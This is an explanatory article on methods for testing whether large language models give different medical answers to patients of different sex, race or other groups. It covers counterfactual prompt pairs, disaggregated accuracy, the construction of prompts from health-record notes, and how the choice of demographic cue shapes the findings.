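# Testing whether language models give different medical answers to different groups of patients

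## What does it mean for a model's medical answers to differ between patients?

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to reply to what users write. Patients now describe their symptoms to these models, and doctors try them out on diagnoses and treatment plans. A model can give good medical answers on average and still give worse ones to some groups of patients. Researchers test for this by asking a model the same question about many patients and comparing the answers.

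A prompt is the text that a user gives the model. To keep the question constant, researchers write a prompt template, a fixed text with blank slots, and fill in one patient's details at a time. A simple template might be: "A patient (AGE, SEX) has had SYMPTOM for DURATION. How soon should this patient see a doctor?" Researchers could fill it in for a 58-year-old woman who has had a tight chest for two hours, then for a 24-year-old man who has had a sore throat for three days.

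The patient details usually come from a health-record note or a vignette. A health-record note is free text that a clinician wrote about a real patient and stored in an electronic health record. A vignette is a short description of a patient that someone wrote for a test or for teaching. Researchers can sort patients from either source into subgroups that share a symptom, a diagnosis or a demographic trait such as age, sex or race, so people with chest pain are a subgroup, and so are women over 70.

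Most differences between answers are harmless. The woman with the tight chest should get a more urgent answer than the man with the sore throat. But researchers worry that a model may be wrong more often about some patients than about others, or that its answer may depend on a trait irrelevant to the medical question.

### Why researchers expect differences

Researchers in the United States have found for decades that patients from racial and ethnic minorities tend to receive lower-quality care than white patients, even when insurance and income are similar. Pain treatment is one of the most studied cases. Language models learn from text that came out of this system. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) warned that training data contain patterns that reflect health inequities, and that models could therefore perform differently across populations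 or repeat racist misconceptions about why health disparities exist. *Same child, different risk* cites work by Omiye and colleagues in which four major commercial models repeated debunked claims about race and the body. But the training text also includes treatment guidelines and research on disparities, so the size and even the direction of the effect in a given model are hard to predict and have to be measured.

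### Comparing different patients

Suppose a hospital runs a model on a thousand past cases and checks each output against a reference answer, the answer that the test treats as correct. The hospital can then work out how often the model was right for men and for women, or for patients with and without diabetes. Researchers call this disaggregated evaluation. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, give it a formal statement. Their subject is models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, but the logic carries over to written answers that someone marks right or wrong. Let A be the patient's group, R the model's output, Y the true outcome and m a score such as accuracy. The model performs equally across groups if

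E[m(Y, R) | A = a] = E[m(Y, R)] for every group a,

which means that the average score within each group equals the average score over everyone.

This comparison shows whether the model is right more often for one group than for another among the patients who actually turn up, but it reveals little about why. Groups rarely have the same mix of cases, and Pfohl and colleagues show that when the mix differs, even the best possible model will usually score differently from group to group.

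Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, whoever the patient is. If 80% of group A's cases are easy but only 50% of group B's are, the model scores 90% for A and 82.5% for B, even though it is equally accurate for both groups on cases of the same difficulty. Equal scores can also hide a real difference. If 90% of B's cases are easy, and the model is right on only 93% of B's easy cases and 63% of B's hard ones, B's overall score is 90%, the same as A's, although the model does worse for B on both kinds of case.

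Researchers can correct for this by comparing similar cases across groups, or by reweighting the cases so that each group has the same mix. But they have to decide which differences between groups to correct for, and Pfohl and colleagues argue that this decision requires explicit assumptions about what causes what.

The problem is harder when the reference answer comes from the medical record. If doctors have tended to miss a disease in one group, the record will show those patients as healthy, and a model that misses the disease in the same patients will be scored as accurate. An evaluator who doesn't already know how the record is biased can't detect this from the averages, however carefully they analyze them.

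### Changing one trait in the same case

Researchers can avoid the problem of case mix by writing counterfactual pairs. Each pair consists of two prompts that describe the same case and are meant to differ only in one trait of the patient. For example, the 58-year-old woman with a tight chest becomes a 58-year-old man with a tight chest. Researchers run both prompts and calculate the flip rate, which is the share of pairs in which the answer changes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises audits of emergency triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) in which swapping the patient's gender gave flip rates between 9.9% and 43.8% across five commercial models.

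A counterfactual pair tests whether a trait, as the prompt expresses it, changes the model's answer. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no reference answer, because a tester can see that two answers differ without knowing which is right.

That is also its main weakness. A model that gives the same bad advice to both patients has a flip rate of zero. A flip may also be medically appropriate. Lower abdominal pain in a woman of 30 raises the possibility of a pregnancy outside the womb, and a model that ignored her sex would be dangerous. Models can also give different answers to an identical prompt on two runs, so part of any flip rate is unrelated to the patient.

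Swapping "man" for "woman" in a patient's record also leaves out other ways in which the records of real men and women differ. Men and women may have different diseases or describe the same disease differently, and clinicians may choose different words when writing notes about them.

A model can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on the other. Its answers might stay the same when the race label changes, yet be less accurate for a group whose illnesses are rarer in its training text. Or its answers might often change when the patient's stated sex changes, sometimes towards the right answer and sometimes away from it, so that its accuracy is the same for men and women.

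### What the early studies did

Much of the early research could support neither comparison, because its prompts did not describe a particular patient. The best record of this is *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024), often called the QUEST review after the evaluation framework it proposes. It covers 142 studies, published between January 2018 and February 2024, in which people, usually clinicians, graded a model's medical answers. The reviewers describe most of the prompts as "patient-agnostic". Their example is a question about why one's vision has suddenly blurred, with no age, history or examination attached.

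A smaller set of studies filled prompt templates with patients' details from health-record notes or vignettes. Tam and colleagues write that this lets researchers compare a model's performance across subgroups with different symptoms, diagnoses and demographic traits. That is possible in principle, but the two studies they cite for vignettes fell far short of it.

Sorin, Klang and colleagues (2023), in *Large language model (ChatGPT) as a support tool for breast tumor board*, studied the cases of ten consecutive women that went before the breast tumour board at one Israeli hospital in January 2023. A tumour board is a meeting of specialists who decide together how to treat a cancer patient. One researcher, who did not know what the board had decided, condensed each woman's clinic notes, scans and pathology results into a vignette. (These vignettes described real patients, so the line between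 a note and a vignette is less sharp than the definitions suggest.) A colleague pasted each vignette into ChatGPT-3.5 and asked for the next step: surgery and of what type, drug treatment before surgery, or more tests.

ChatGPT's recommendation resembled the board's in seven cases out of ten. Two senior radiologists also graded the answers from 1 to 5. The first radiologist's mean grade for the recommendations was 3.7 according to the body of the paper but 4.3 according to its abstract, and the second's was 4.0. ChatGPT sometimes suggested consulting a team of specialists, but it never included a radiologist. Sorin and colleagues suspected that the model was reproducing the public's habit of overlooking radiologists, which it had learned from internet text.

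The researchers did not compare subgroups, and they acknowledged how little ten patients could show. All eight women with invasive ductal carcinoma, the most common breast cancer, had tumours sensitive to oestrogen, so harder types were missing. But the paper lists each patient's age alongside the model's and the board's recommendations, so the results can be split by age. The model agreed with the board on four of the five women under 50 (80%) and three of the five over 50 (60%). This 20-point gap does not indicate a serious difference by age, because it is the smallest gap possible when seven matches are split between two groups of five.

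Allahqoli, Ghiasvand and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic and Management Performance of ChatGPT in Obstetrics and Gynecology*, tested ChatGPT in Iran in March 2023 on 30 cases from six areas of the specialty. They gave each patient's history and examination results to ChatGPT and to a gynaecologist, and compared the answers. ChatGPT handled 27 of the 30 cases correctly. The cases came from an electronic book, which the researchers said may have biased the result. With an average of five cases per area and three errors in total, there is too little data to tell whether ChatGPT is weaker in some of these subgroups than in others.

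### Why small samples cannot be split

These two studies were fairly typical in size. In the QUEST review, studies that tested a model as an aid to diagnosis or treatment had a median of 22 outputs and two human raters. A few much larger studies raised the mean to 89 outputs. Studies of medical exams and teaching had a median of 50 outputs and three raters, so the work closest to patient care rested on less evidence. Tam and colleagues suggest that qualified raters for clinical decisions are harder to recruit and cost more.

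With the 22 outputs split into two equal groups, each answer accounts for about nine percentage points of its group's accuracy. If the model is right 80% of the time for both groups, chance alone will often produce a sizeable gap, though only about one study in twenty will show a gap larger than 33 points. A study this small could not reliably distinguish a real ten-point difference from chance. Unequal groups make the problem worse, because a minority that makes up a tenth of the patients would contribute only about two of the 22 outputs. With two raters, a single disputed grade can change the result for a group that small.

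Tam and colleagues recommend at least 130 samples for decision support, based on the upper end of the sample sizes in earlier studies. That is a reasonable minimum for judging a model overall, but splitting 130 samples between two groups leaves a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on the difference between them. Reducing that margin to five points takes roughly 490 samples per group.

Statistical methods can partly compensate for a small sample. Evaluations usually score each group separately. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) argues that this is often uninformative when groups are small, and proposes a regression that uses the data from all the groups to estimate each group's score. It reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations, though the median decision-support study had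 fewer than 25 in total.

The literature has grown much larger since the QUEST review. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,048 used data from real patients, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. At least a quarter of all the studies had samples smaller than 30.

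Researchers still rarely compare groups, even when they have enough patients to do so. *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* reviews 40 studies of models that work with children's clinical records. Only two included a subgroup analysis, and one tested whether the model was fair across groups of patients.

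## How is a patient's record or a written case turned into a prompt?

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model judges chest pain to be as urgent in women as in men. They have notes from an emergency department, where a triage nurse gave each patient a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. A typical note might look like this fictional one:

> Ms Carol Whitfield, 58F, brought in by husband 3 March 21:40. Chest tight x 2 hrs, came on climbing stairs, nauseous. Hx high BP, type 2 diabetes. Takes amlodipine, metformin. BP 148/86, HR 96, RR 18, temp 36.8, sats 97% on air. Triage level 2. 23:30: troponin raised, heart attack, admit to cardiology.

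Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The researchers can't paste this note into a prompt unchanged, so they decide what to do with each detail.

| Detail in the note | What the researchers do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Name, date and time | Delete them | They could identify the patient |
| "58F" | Move it to slots for age and sex | The test will vary the patient's sex |
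| "Ms" | Delete it | It would contradict "man" in the other version |
| "Brought in by husband" | Delete it | With "man" in the slot, it would change a second trait, sexual orientation |
| Symptoms, history, medicines, vital signs | Keep them and spell out the abbreviations | The nurse had this information |
| "Triage level 2" | Move it to the answer sheet | It is the reference answer |
| Troponin, diagnosis, admission | Delete them | The nurse did not have them, and they give the answer away |

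The filled prompt could then read:

> You are an expert in emergency triage. Choose a level of urgency for this patient, from 1 (needs life-saving treatment immediately) to 5 (stable and needs only an examination). Use only the information given, and do not guess at missing findings.
>
> Patient: 58-year-old woman
>
> Complaint: tight chest for two hours, which began while she was climbing stairs; nausea
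>
> History: high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes
>
> Medicines: amlodipine, metformin
>
> Vital signs: blood pressure 148/86, heart rate 96, breathing rate 18, temperature 36.8 °C, oxygen saturation 97% without extra oxygen
>
> Answer with only the number.

The text after each colon fills a slot, and the rest is the fixed template. To complete the counterfactual pair, the researchers replace "woman" with "man" and change nothing else. If they use the nurse's level 2 as the reference answer for both versions, they assume that the nurse was right and that sex should make no difference in this case.

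### Taking details out of real notes

Many tests on real notes use MIMIC-IV, a database of patients from one Boston hospital. In *MIMIC-IV-Note*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2023) released 331,794 discharge summaries from the database, the long accounts that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. They used a set of rules and a neural network to find identifying details in the notes, and replaced each one with three underscores. A manual review of discharge summaries found no remaining identifying details.

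Removing identifying details from records protects patients but also removes information that a tester needs. *DeVisE* (Tagliabue, Boll and colleagues, 2025), a test on intensive-care patients, includes a note that omits the patient's age but keeps the word "female". To vary age or ethnicity, the researchers had to take the patient's details from other tables in the database and add them to the note. To vary sex, a tester also has to find every word in the note that reveals it.

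Text that gives away the answer is harder to find. Zhou, Di Eugenio and Cheng (2024), in *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare*, asked models to predict from MIMIC-IV notes whether patients would die within a year. They deleted the discharge instructions because a hospice referral would have revealed the outcome.

*EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter rule to 154,834 emergency visits from MIMIC-IV, keeping only the records dated before the patient's admission to hospital. Even so, 43% of the diagnoses that this early evidence clearly supported appeared word for word in the prompt. Models without special training found 37–65% of those, but only 3–31% of the diagnoses they had to infer. A clinician working from the same prompts did about equally well on both (45% and 48%). If doctors name the diagnosis more often in one group's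 notes, a model could seem better at diagnosing that group only because it can copy more diagnoses from the prompt.

The dates are also imperfect. Li and colleagues filtered laboratory results by the time recorded for the test, but doctors typically could not read a result until 1.2 hours after that time. Some prompts may therefore include results that the doctors did not have yet.

Researchers also often shorten notes, sometimes with a model. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) compared original notes with a model's rephrased versions. The rephrased notes worked about as well for three prediction tasks, but scores for assigning detailed diagnosis codes fell by 4–10%. Most of that loss disappeared when the model rephrased each note in pieces rather than all at once. Tagliabue and colleagues used a model only to copy vital signs out of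 notes, but it still made errors in about 5% of cases, and they corrected these by hand.

### Instructions, answer format and settings

The fixed part of a template also affects the result. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on children's emergency visits. Its template gives the model a role, defines the five triage levels, and tells it to judge only by clinical condition and ignore a list of details including race, language, insurance and housing. The case follows, and some versions add one line about the patient, such as "Insurance Status: Uninsured". The model must answer with a single level.

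Most users would never type a list of details to ignore, so these results may understate how much such details matter in ordinary use. On the other hand, Aljohani and colleagues compared each prompt that had an extra line with one that had none, which mixes the effect of the trait with the effect of adding any line. One model changed its answer in 15.9% of cases when the line identified the patient as White and in 19.0% when it identified the patient as Black, so most of the second figure probably has little to do with the patient being Black. The chest-pain template avoids this problem by swapping one word for another.

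Researchers also have to choose whether the model picks from a fixed set of answers or responds in free text. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, ran twelve models on 2,576 medical exam questions, first with the answer choices and then without them. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Fixed answers are much easier to compare between patients, but a model that can recognise the right option may not be able to produce it when a patient describes a problem.

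A model usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Zhou and colleagues set it at 0.3. Nananukul and Kejriwal set it at 0, so that the model would nearly always choose the most likely word. Aljohani and colleagues also turned random sampling off, then ran the same 352 cases five times to check whether the answers stayed the same. Seven of their ten models gave identical answers every time. One small model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 3.7% of cases, and the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Turning randomness off makes a test easier to repeat, but people who use a chatbot usually get answers with some randomness in them.

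Researchers should save every prompt exactly as they sent it. Tagliabue and colleagues ran a file-comparison program on each original and altered note to check that only the intended detail had changed. Companies update their hosted models without notice, so Nananukul and Kejriwal logged the exact model identifier, the settings and the time of every request.

### Where the cases come from

Real notes show what models would face in a hospital, including disorder and gaps. In *Patient-Zero* (2025), physicians complained that real records were chaotic or incomplete and rated them 3.31 on average, against 3.81 for model-generated records. Researchers are often tempted to avoid such records. Aljohani and colleagues selected their 352 cases from about 117,600 visits partly because the records were relatively complete. Selecting this way makes prompts clearer, but it excludes patients with thin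 records, who may be more common in some groups.

The bigger weakness of real notes is that the reference answer can be incomplete. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) points out that a chart records only what clinicians documented. The diagnoses in *EarlyDx* come from billing records, so a model loses marks for suggesting a blood clot that the doctor sensibly considered and ruled out.

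Real notes are less likely than public questions to appear in a model's training data because access to them is restricted, but they could still appear there. Li and colleagues tested their models for memorised MIMIC text.

Vignettes written by clinicians give the tester more control, because the writer decides which facts to include and can build the case around an agreed answer. But choosing the relevant facts is a large part of a doctor's work, and in a vignette the writer has already done it. Published vignettes and their answers may also be in the model's training data.

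Licensing-exam questions come with official answers and are available in the thousands, but they are also the most likely to have appeared in models' training data. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer choices and asked them to write the question. The best model produced a match for 26.8% of the questions and the weakest for 9.3%, though some matches may have been guesses based on distinctive choices. Models scored 7.4 percentage points higher on the questions they could reconstruct, but most of their correct answers were to questions they could not reconstruct, so memorization explains only part of their scores. It could still distort a counterfactual test, because a model may have memorized the original question but not the edited version.

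Exam writers also tend to mention a patient's race when it is a clue. Zhou and colleagues selected exam questions about patients from particular ethnic groups, and GPT-4 correctly answered 84% of those about White patients and 62% of those about African American patients. But each group had different questions, so differences between the cases could explain the gap.

Computer-written cases avoid the privacy problem and, if they are new, the memory problem. Park and colleagues built an open set of synthetic records from known facts, so testers could check every answer. Physicians who tried to tell these records from real ones were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

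Other synthetic records are less convincing. In *Almost Clinical* (2026), a professor of mental health nursing found model-written records broadly realistic but noticed wording that clinicians would be unlikely to use, such as explanations in referral letters. *EHRStruct* (2025) gave models the same tasks on simulated records and on real intensive-care data. On one task, DeepSeek-V3 scored 90 on the simulated records and 59 on the real ones. A model that writes test cases may also introduce stereotypes, for example by making nearly all patients with one disease men.

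### Who may send real notes to a model

To use MIMIC-IV, researchers must take a course on research with human subjects, get approval from PhysioNet (the archive that hosts the data), and sign an agreement not to share access. Sending a note to a company's model counts as sharing.

In 2023, PhysioNet suggested a few cloud services that researchers could use under certain conditions, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service with human review turned off. Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-4 that way. PhysioNet's current guidance, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), names no approved services and strongly recommends running models locally. Researchers may use an outside service only if they can verify that it doesn't store or train on any data, or let any employee read the notes.

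These rules favour models that researchers can download. Seven of the eight models in *DeVisE* were downloadable, and Tagliabue and colleagues ran the eighth, GPT-4.1-mini, in a private environment. The chatbots that patients use are much easier to test on vignettes, so the models tested on real notes are often different ones.

The rules also make results harder to check. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) treat anything derived from the data as sensitive, so researchers are asked to share it only through PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the original data. They can freely publish an empty prompt template, but not a full set of prompts filled in with patient data.

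### The same patients as long notes and short templates

Tests with vignettes and tests with real notes usually differ in their patients as well as their text. *DeVisE* avoids this problem by using the same patients for both. Tagliabue and colleagues took 1,001 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV and wrote two prompts for each. One contained the raw note, cut down to what doctors knew at admission, and the other contained only the patient's age, sex, ethnicity and vital signs.

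The two versions could be very different. One raw note describes a woman with advanced lung cancer and a previous heart attack who arrives short of breath and is receiving oxygen through a face mask. The short version gives her age (67), sex, ethnicity and five lines of vital signs, but leaves out the cancer and the oxygen.

The researchers then changed one detail at a time, for example raising her heart rate from 94 to 120. They drew new values for each vital sign from several bands, most of them abnormal. Eight models predicted whether the patient would die in hospital and which of four ranges her length of stay would fall into. The table shows the results for changes in vital signs, averaged across the eight models.

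| | Death: raw note | Death: template | Length of stay: raw note | Length of stay: template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that flipped | 4.4% | 21.9% | 3.4% | 29.0% |
| Predicted risk or stay moved in the expected direction | 67.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 84% | 29% | 26% |

With the template, predictions of death flipped five times as often as with raw notes, and predictions of length of stay more than eight times as often. A flip can be correct, since a dangerously low heart rate should raise the predicted risk of death. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the template forces models to rely on the vital signs, while in a raw note other information dilutes them. Some of that dilution is sensible, because a faster heartbeat is weaker evidence about a patient's chances when the note also mentions the cancer. But with raw notes the predictions moved the wrong way,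 or not at all, about a third of the time, so the models may also have missed important changes.

The models were also poor at both tasks. Only 7% of the patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would have been 93% accurate. For length of stay, random guessing would be about 25% accurate. Against the trend, GPT-OSS-120B's death predictions flipped less often under the template, falling from 4.1% to 1.6%. Its scores suggest it was predicting survival for almost everyone, which leaves few predictions to flip.

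Changing demographic details had a smaller average effect than changing vital signs. Among the demographic details, age had the largest effect. Changing a patient's sex or ethnicity flipped up to 23% of predictions, depending on the model and group. Where the differences were statistically significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for women and for White and Asian patients.

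The table compares raw notes with templates only for vital signs, so it doesn't show whether short prompts also exaggerate the effect of ethnicity or sex. They might, because a patient's ethnicity takes up one of the template's eight lines but only a word or two of a long note. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that whenever researchers compare the effects of two changes to a prompt, they should account for the share of the text each change edits.

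But the results of Aljohani and colleagues point the other way. They used the same template for their 352 real emergency records and 245 vignettes in the style of a triage handbook. When they added a line about race or language, eight of the nine remaining models changed their answers more often on the real records. GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer in 52.8% of real cases and 26.3% of vignettes. The two sets describe different patients, and handbook cases may illustrate a triage level so clearly that an extra line rarely changes the answer. Real patients are more often on the border between two levels.

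A test that uses only short cases can therefore show that a model responds to a trait, but its flip rate is a poor estimate of how often the trait would change answers in a hospital. That rate could be too high or too low. A tester with access to real notes can measure the error by running the same patients as short cases and as real notes, as Tagliabue and colleagues did, and varying ethnicity and sex as well as vital signs.

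## How does a test tell the model which group the patient belongs to?

The chest-pain prompt signals the patient's sex with one word, "woman", and gives no sign of her race. To compare Black and White patients, a tester has to add a cue, meaning words that signal a patient's group. Most cues also change something else about the prompt. The table applies the common cues to this prompt.

| Cue | Example | What else it may change |
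|---|---|---|
| Label for every group | "58-year-old Black woman" or "58-year-old White woman" | How guarded the answer is, because the prompt raises race openly |
| Label for one group only | "58-year-old Black woman" or "58-year-old woman" | Whether race comes up at all |
| Prefix on an existing case | "A 58-year-old Black woman presents with the following." | Facts in the case, if the prefix contradicts them |
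| Pronouns | "She has had a tight chest" or "He has had a tight chest" | Little, if the tester changes only the words about the patient |
| Name | "Patient: Latoya" or "Patient: Claire" | Apparent social class and age |
| Writing style | "My chest been tight two hours" or "My chest has been tight for two hours" | Formality and reading level |
| Language | The same message in Spanish or in English | How well the model understands the message |
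| Earlier conversation | A previous chat with the same user, about cars for example | Length and topic |
| Traces in a note | "Skin pale, husband at bedside" | Symptoms and family circumstances |

### Labels and prefixes

Models pick up a stated label more reliably than any other cue. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models to guess users' race from their prompts. When the prompt said the user was Black, GPT-5.2 guessed correctly 99.3% of the time and Llama-3.1 8B 99.4%, but OLMo-2, a small open model, was correct only 65.1% of the time.

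But *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* suggests that a label could trigger a guarded answer where a name would not, because developers train chat models to respond carefully to traits such as race.

Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, found some evidence that a model's answers depend on how the test indicates gender. They gave GPT-4o sentences describing symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and made it match each one to "women", "men" or the irrelevant word "basketball". In a second version, they replaced the two gender words with a woman's name and a man's name. With the explicit words, GPT-4o generally chose women more often than clinical data would justify. With names, its choices were either close to even or close to the clinical data. The researchers suspect that the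 explicit words trigger the model's training against bias, which over-corrects. They did not test that explanation directly, and matching a symptom to a sex is a different task from advising a patient.

Some tests label only one group and leave the other unmarked, on the assumption that a model treats an unmarked patient as White. Tonneau and colleagues found that this assumption holds for some models but not others. With no cue about race, Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2 classified nearly every user as White, while GPT-5.2 usually answered that the user's race was unknown. The same pair of prompts could therefore compare Black patients with White patients in one model, and with patients of unknown race in another.

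A prefix is the easiest way to add a label, because a tester can attach it to thousands of existing cases without editing them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) put six prefixes, each combining male or female with White, Black or Hispanic, in front of 150 medical licensing questions. It ran six models and compared each answer with the same model's answer to the question without a prefix. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. That total is hard to reconcile with the paper's rates for individual models, which range from 16.0% to 59.3% and average 36%. Each model had the same number of comparisons, so the overall rate should match that average.

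The prefixes themselves are a bigger problem. The code was supposed to keep the patient's age when a question opened with one, and otherwise write "45-year-old". One of the resulting prompts introduces a 45-year-old white man who "presents with a 25-year-old woman". Google's medical model MedGemma changed its answer to this question under four of the six prefixes. Without a prefix, its reasoning had mentioned that the patient was a young adult, so the false age may have caused some of the changes. Another prompt introduces a 45-year-old Black man before a question about a research study's statistics, which doesn't involve a patient.

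Purkayastha and colleagues acknowledge the clash and call their method a stress test that does not isolate the effect of race or sex. They also ran the models with some randomness and compared each answer with a single baseline answer, so some answers would have changed even without the prefix. Comparing the prefixes with one another would remove only part of the problem, because "male" contradicts a case about a woman and "female" does not.

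### Names

Names are more natural than labels, since a patient's name often appears in a record or a chatbot's memory of its user. But Tonneau and colleagues point out that names convey social class as well as race and sex, a problem long recognised by researchers who send fictitious job applications to employers. Names also suggest age, because they go in and out of fashion. An American called Wendy is probably older than one called Olivia, and age matters in most medical cases.

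A tester who uses only one name per group can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of that name. The pain study used two names per group for this reason. Tonneau and colleagues took 50 names for each combination of race and sex from each of three published lists.

Models also often fail to infer race from a name. Depending on the list of names used, GPT-5.2 identified users with typically Black names as Black only 8.6% to 35.6% of the time, and Llama-3.1 did so 4.7% to 11.2% of the time. If a name-based test finds no difference between groups, the model may be treating them equally, or it may not have connected the names with race.

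### Pronouns, writing style and language

It is easy to swap too many pronouns when changing a patient's gender. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, used a small model to swap the gender in patients' messages. In one message, a 21-year-old woman describes having a seizure while her boyfriend held her, and then seeing a nurse practitioner who did not believe her. The swapped version makes the patient a man and the boyfriend a girlfriend, which keeps the couple heterosexual. But it also changes the nurse practitioner from a woman to a man, so the two versions differ in more than the patient.

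The study covered 61 messages to cancer clinics and 147 health posts from Reddit, leaving out cases where the patient's sex mattered medically. Besides swapping or removing gender, the researchers edited the writing in seven ways. "I've developed a rash" became "I think I've developed a rash" in the hesitant version and "Oh god, I've developed a rash" in the dramatic one. Four models answered each message: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med. All four are much less capable than today's models. The researchers used the smaller Llama to extract from each answer whether the patient should manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

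Because a model's answers vary from run to run, Gourabathina and colleagues also reran the original messages and reported how much more often the answers changed after an edit than on a rerun. The table gives this difference, in percentage points, for the question about managing at home.

| Edit | Answer changed in either direction | Answer switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 |
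| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 |

MIT News, in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, reported that the edits increased advice to self-manage by 7 to 9 percent. In the paper, 7 to 9 percent is how often the answer changed in either direction. Switches towards managing at home rose by about 5 points on average, or about 4 points counting only those that were wrong according to clinicians' answers. The 5-point figure does not account for patients whose advice switched the other way, so the net increase was probably smaller.

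Swapping the patient's gender switched the models' advice towards managing at home as often as typing the message in lower case did. In a second experiment, on 1,333 written cases, each edit cut the accuracy of the models' diagnoses by 7.7 points. A tester who had tried only the gender swap could easily have mistaken a general sensitivity to editing for a response to gender.

The researchers also compared female with male patients. After most edits, advice about whether to see a clinician changed more often for women, and the models more often wrongly stopped recommending a visit. Advice about managing at home changed more often for men overall, but the models more often wrongly switched to telling women to stay at home. Extra spaces produced about 7% more errors for women than for men. The results were similar when the researchers removed all gender markers and grouped patients by the gender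 each model guessed. These gaps are harder to interpret than the effect of an edit, because the women and men were different patients with different complaints.

The edits to the writing stand in for groups of patients. According to MIT News, typos and extra spaces imitate people with limited English or little experience with technology, and hesitant language imitates people with health anxiety. Some of the imitations are crude. For example, the typos come from inserting or replacing letters at random, which yields phrases such as "the pastV feWw days", but people with limited English are more likely to choose the wrong word or tense. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) uses similar edits to compare models' treatment decisions with clinicians'.

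A tester can also translate the whole message. This is realistic, but a worse answer in Spanish may only mean that the model is worse at Spanish or that the translation lost a detail. Aljohani and colleagues avoided both problems by keeping their prompts in English and adding a line about the patient's language. This tests how a model treats patients whose record mentions another language, but not how well it would serve someone who writes in that language.

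### Traces that remain after race is removed

Real notes are difficult to use in these tests because they contain unintended cues to the patient's group. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied nurses' notes on nearly 58,000 Black and White patients at one hospital in Boston and one in New York. They deleted every word that stated a patient's race, then trained several models to predict race from the remaining text.

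They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen White patient. Guessing gives 0.5. The best models reached 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. When 42 physicians each read ten of the Boston notes, they identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses.

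Some of the words that reveal race reflect real differences in disease. For example, "sickle", from sickle cell disease, was associated with Black patients. Other associations are harder to justify medically. "Pale", "reddened" and "bruising" were associated with White patients, possibly because nurses miss these signs on darker skin. "Difficult" was associated with Black patients in Boston, as was "demanding" in New York. Nurses in Boston mentioned a husband in the notes of 64% of married White women and 50% of married Black women. Deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race only reduced the Boston AUC to 0.73.

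Adam and colleagues then simulated how this could affect treatment. They invented a treatment that eligible White patients received more often than equally eligible Black patients, and trained a model on those decisions using notes without any racial terms. When the invented gap was 30 percentage points, the model's recommendation rates for the two groups still differed by nearly 10 points.

All of these models were trained for a single task. The experiment shows that the notes contain information about race, but it doesn't show that a general chatbot uses that information. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a note can be neutral about race. If a tester adds "White" to a Black patient's note, the label may conflict with the rest of the text. The model may then respond less to the label than it would if the whole record fitted it.

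### Different cues can give opposite results

Tonneau and colleagues tested directly whether the choice of cue matters. They used 14.8 million prompts in which a user asks whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to request, or whether an employer or someone else is breaking the law. They chose questions for which race and gender should make no difference, and required each answer to be yes, no or a number. They added a label, a name or an earlier conversation to each question, or rewrote it in African American English, so that "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss".

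For each question, the researchers measured how far a cue moved the model's answer from its answer without a cue. They then calculated the correlation between these shifts for two cues for the same group. A correlation of 1 would mean that both cues moved the answers in the same pattern, and 0 would mean that the patterns were unrelated.

Different lists of names correlated almost perfectly with each other (0.99), and names correlated fairly well with labels (0.84). Earlier conversations had a correlation of about 0.7 with the other cues, and dialect only about 0.49. Across all cue types, the average correlation was 0.66 between two different cues for the same race, but 0.98 between the same type of cue for Black and White users. Part of that 0.98 presumably comes from adding any name or label, whichever group it signals. A high correlation also doesn't rule out bias, because the answers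 for one group could be slightly worse on every question.

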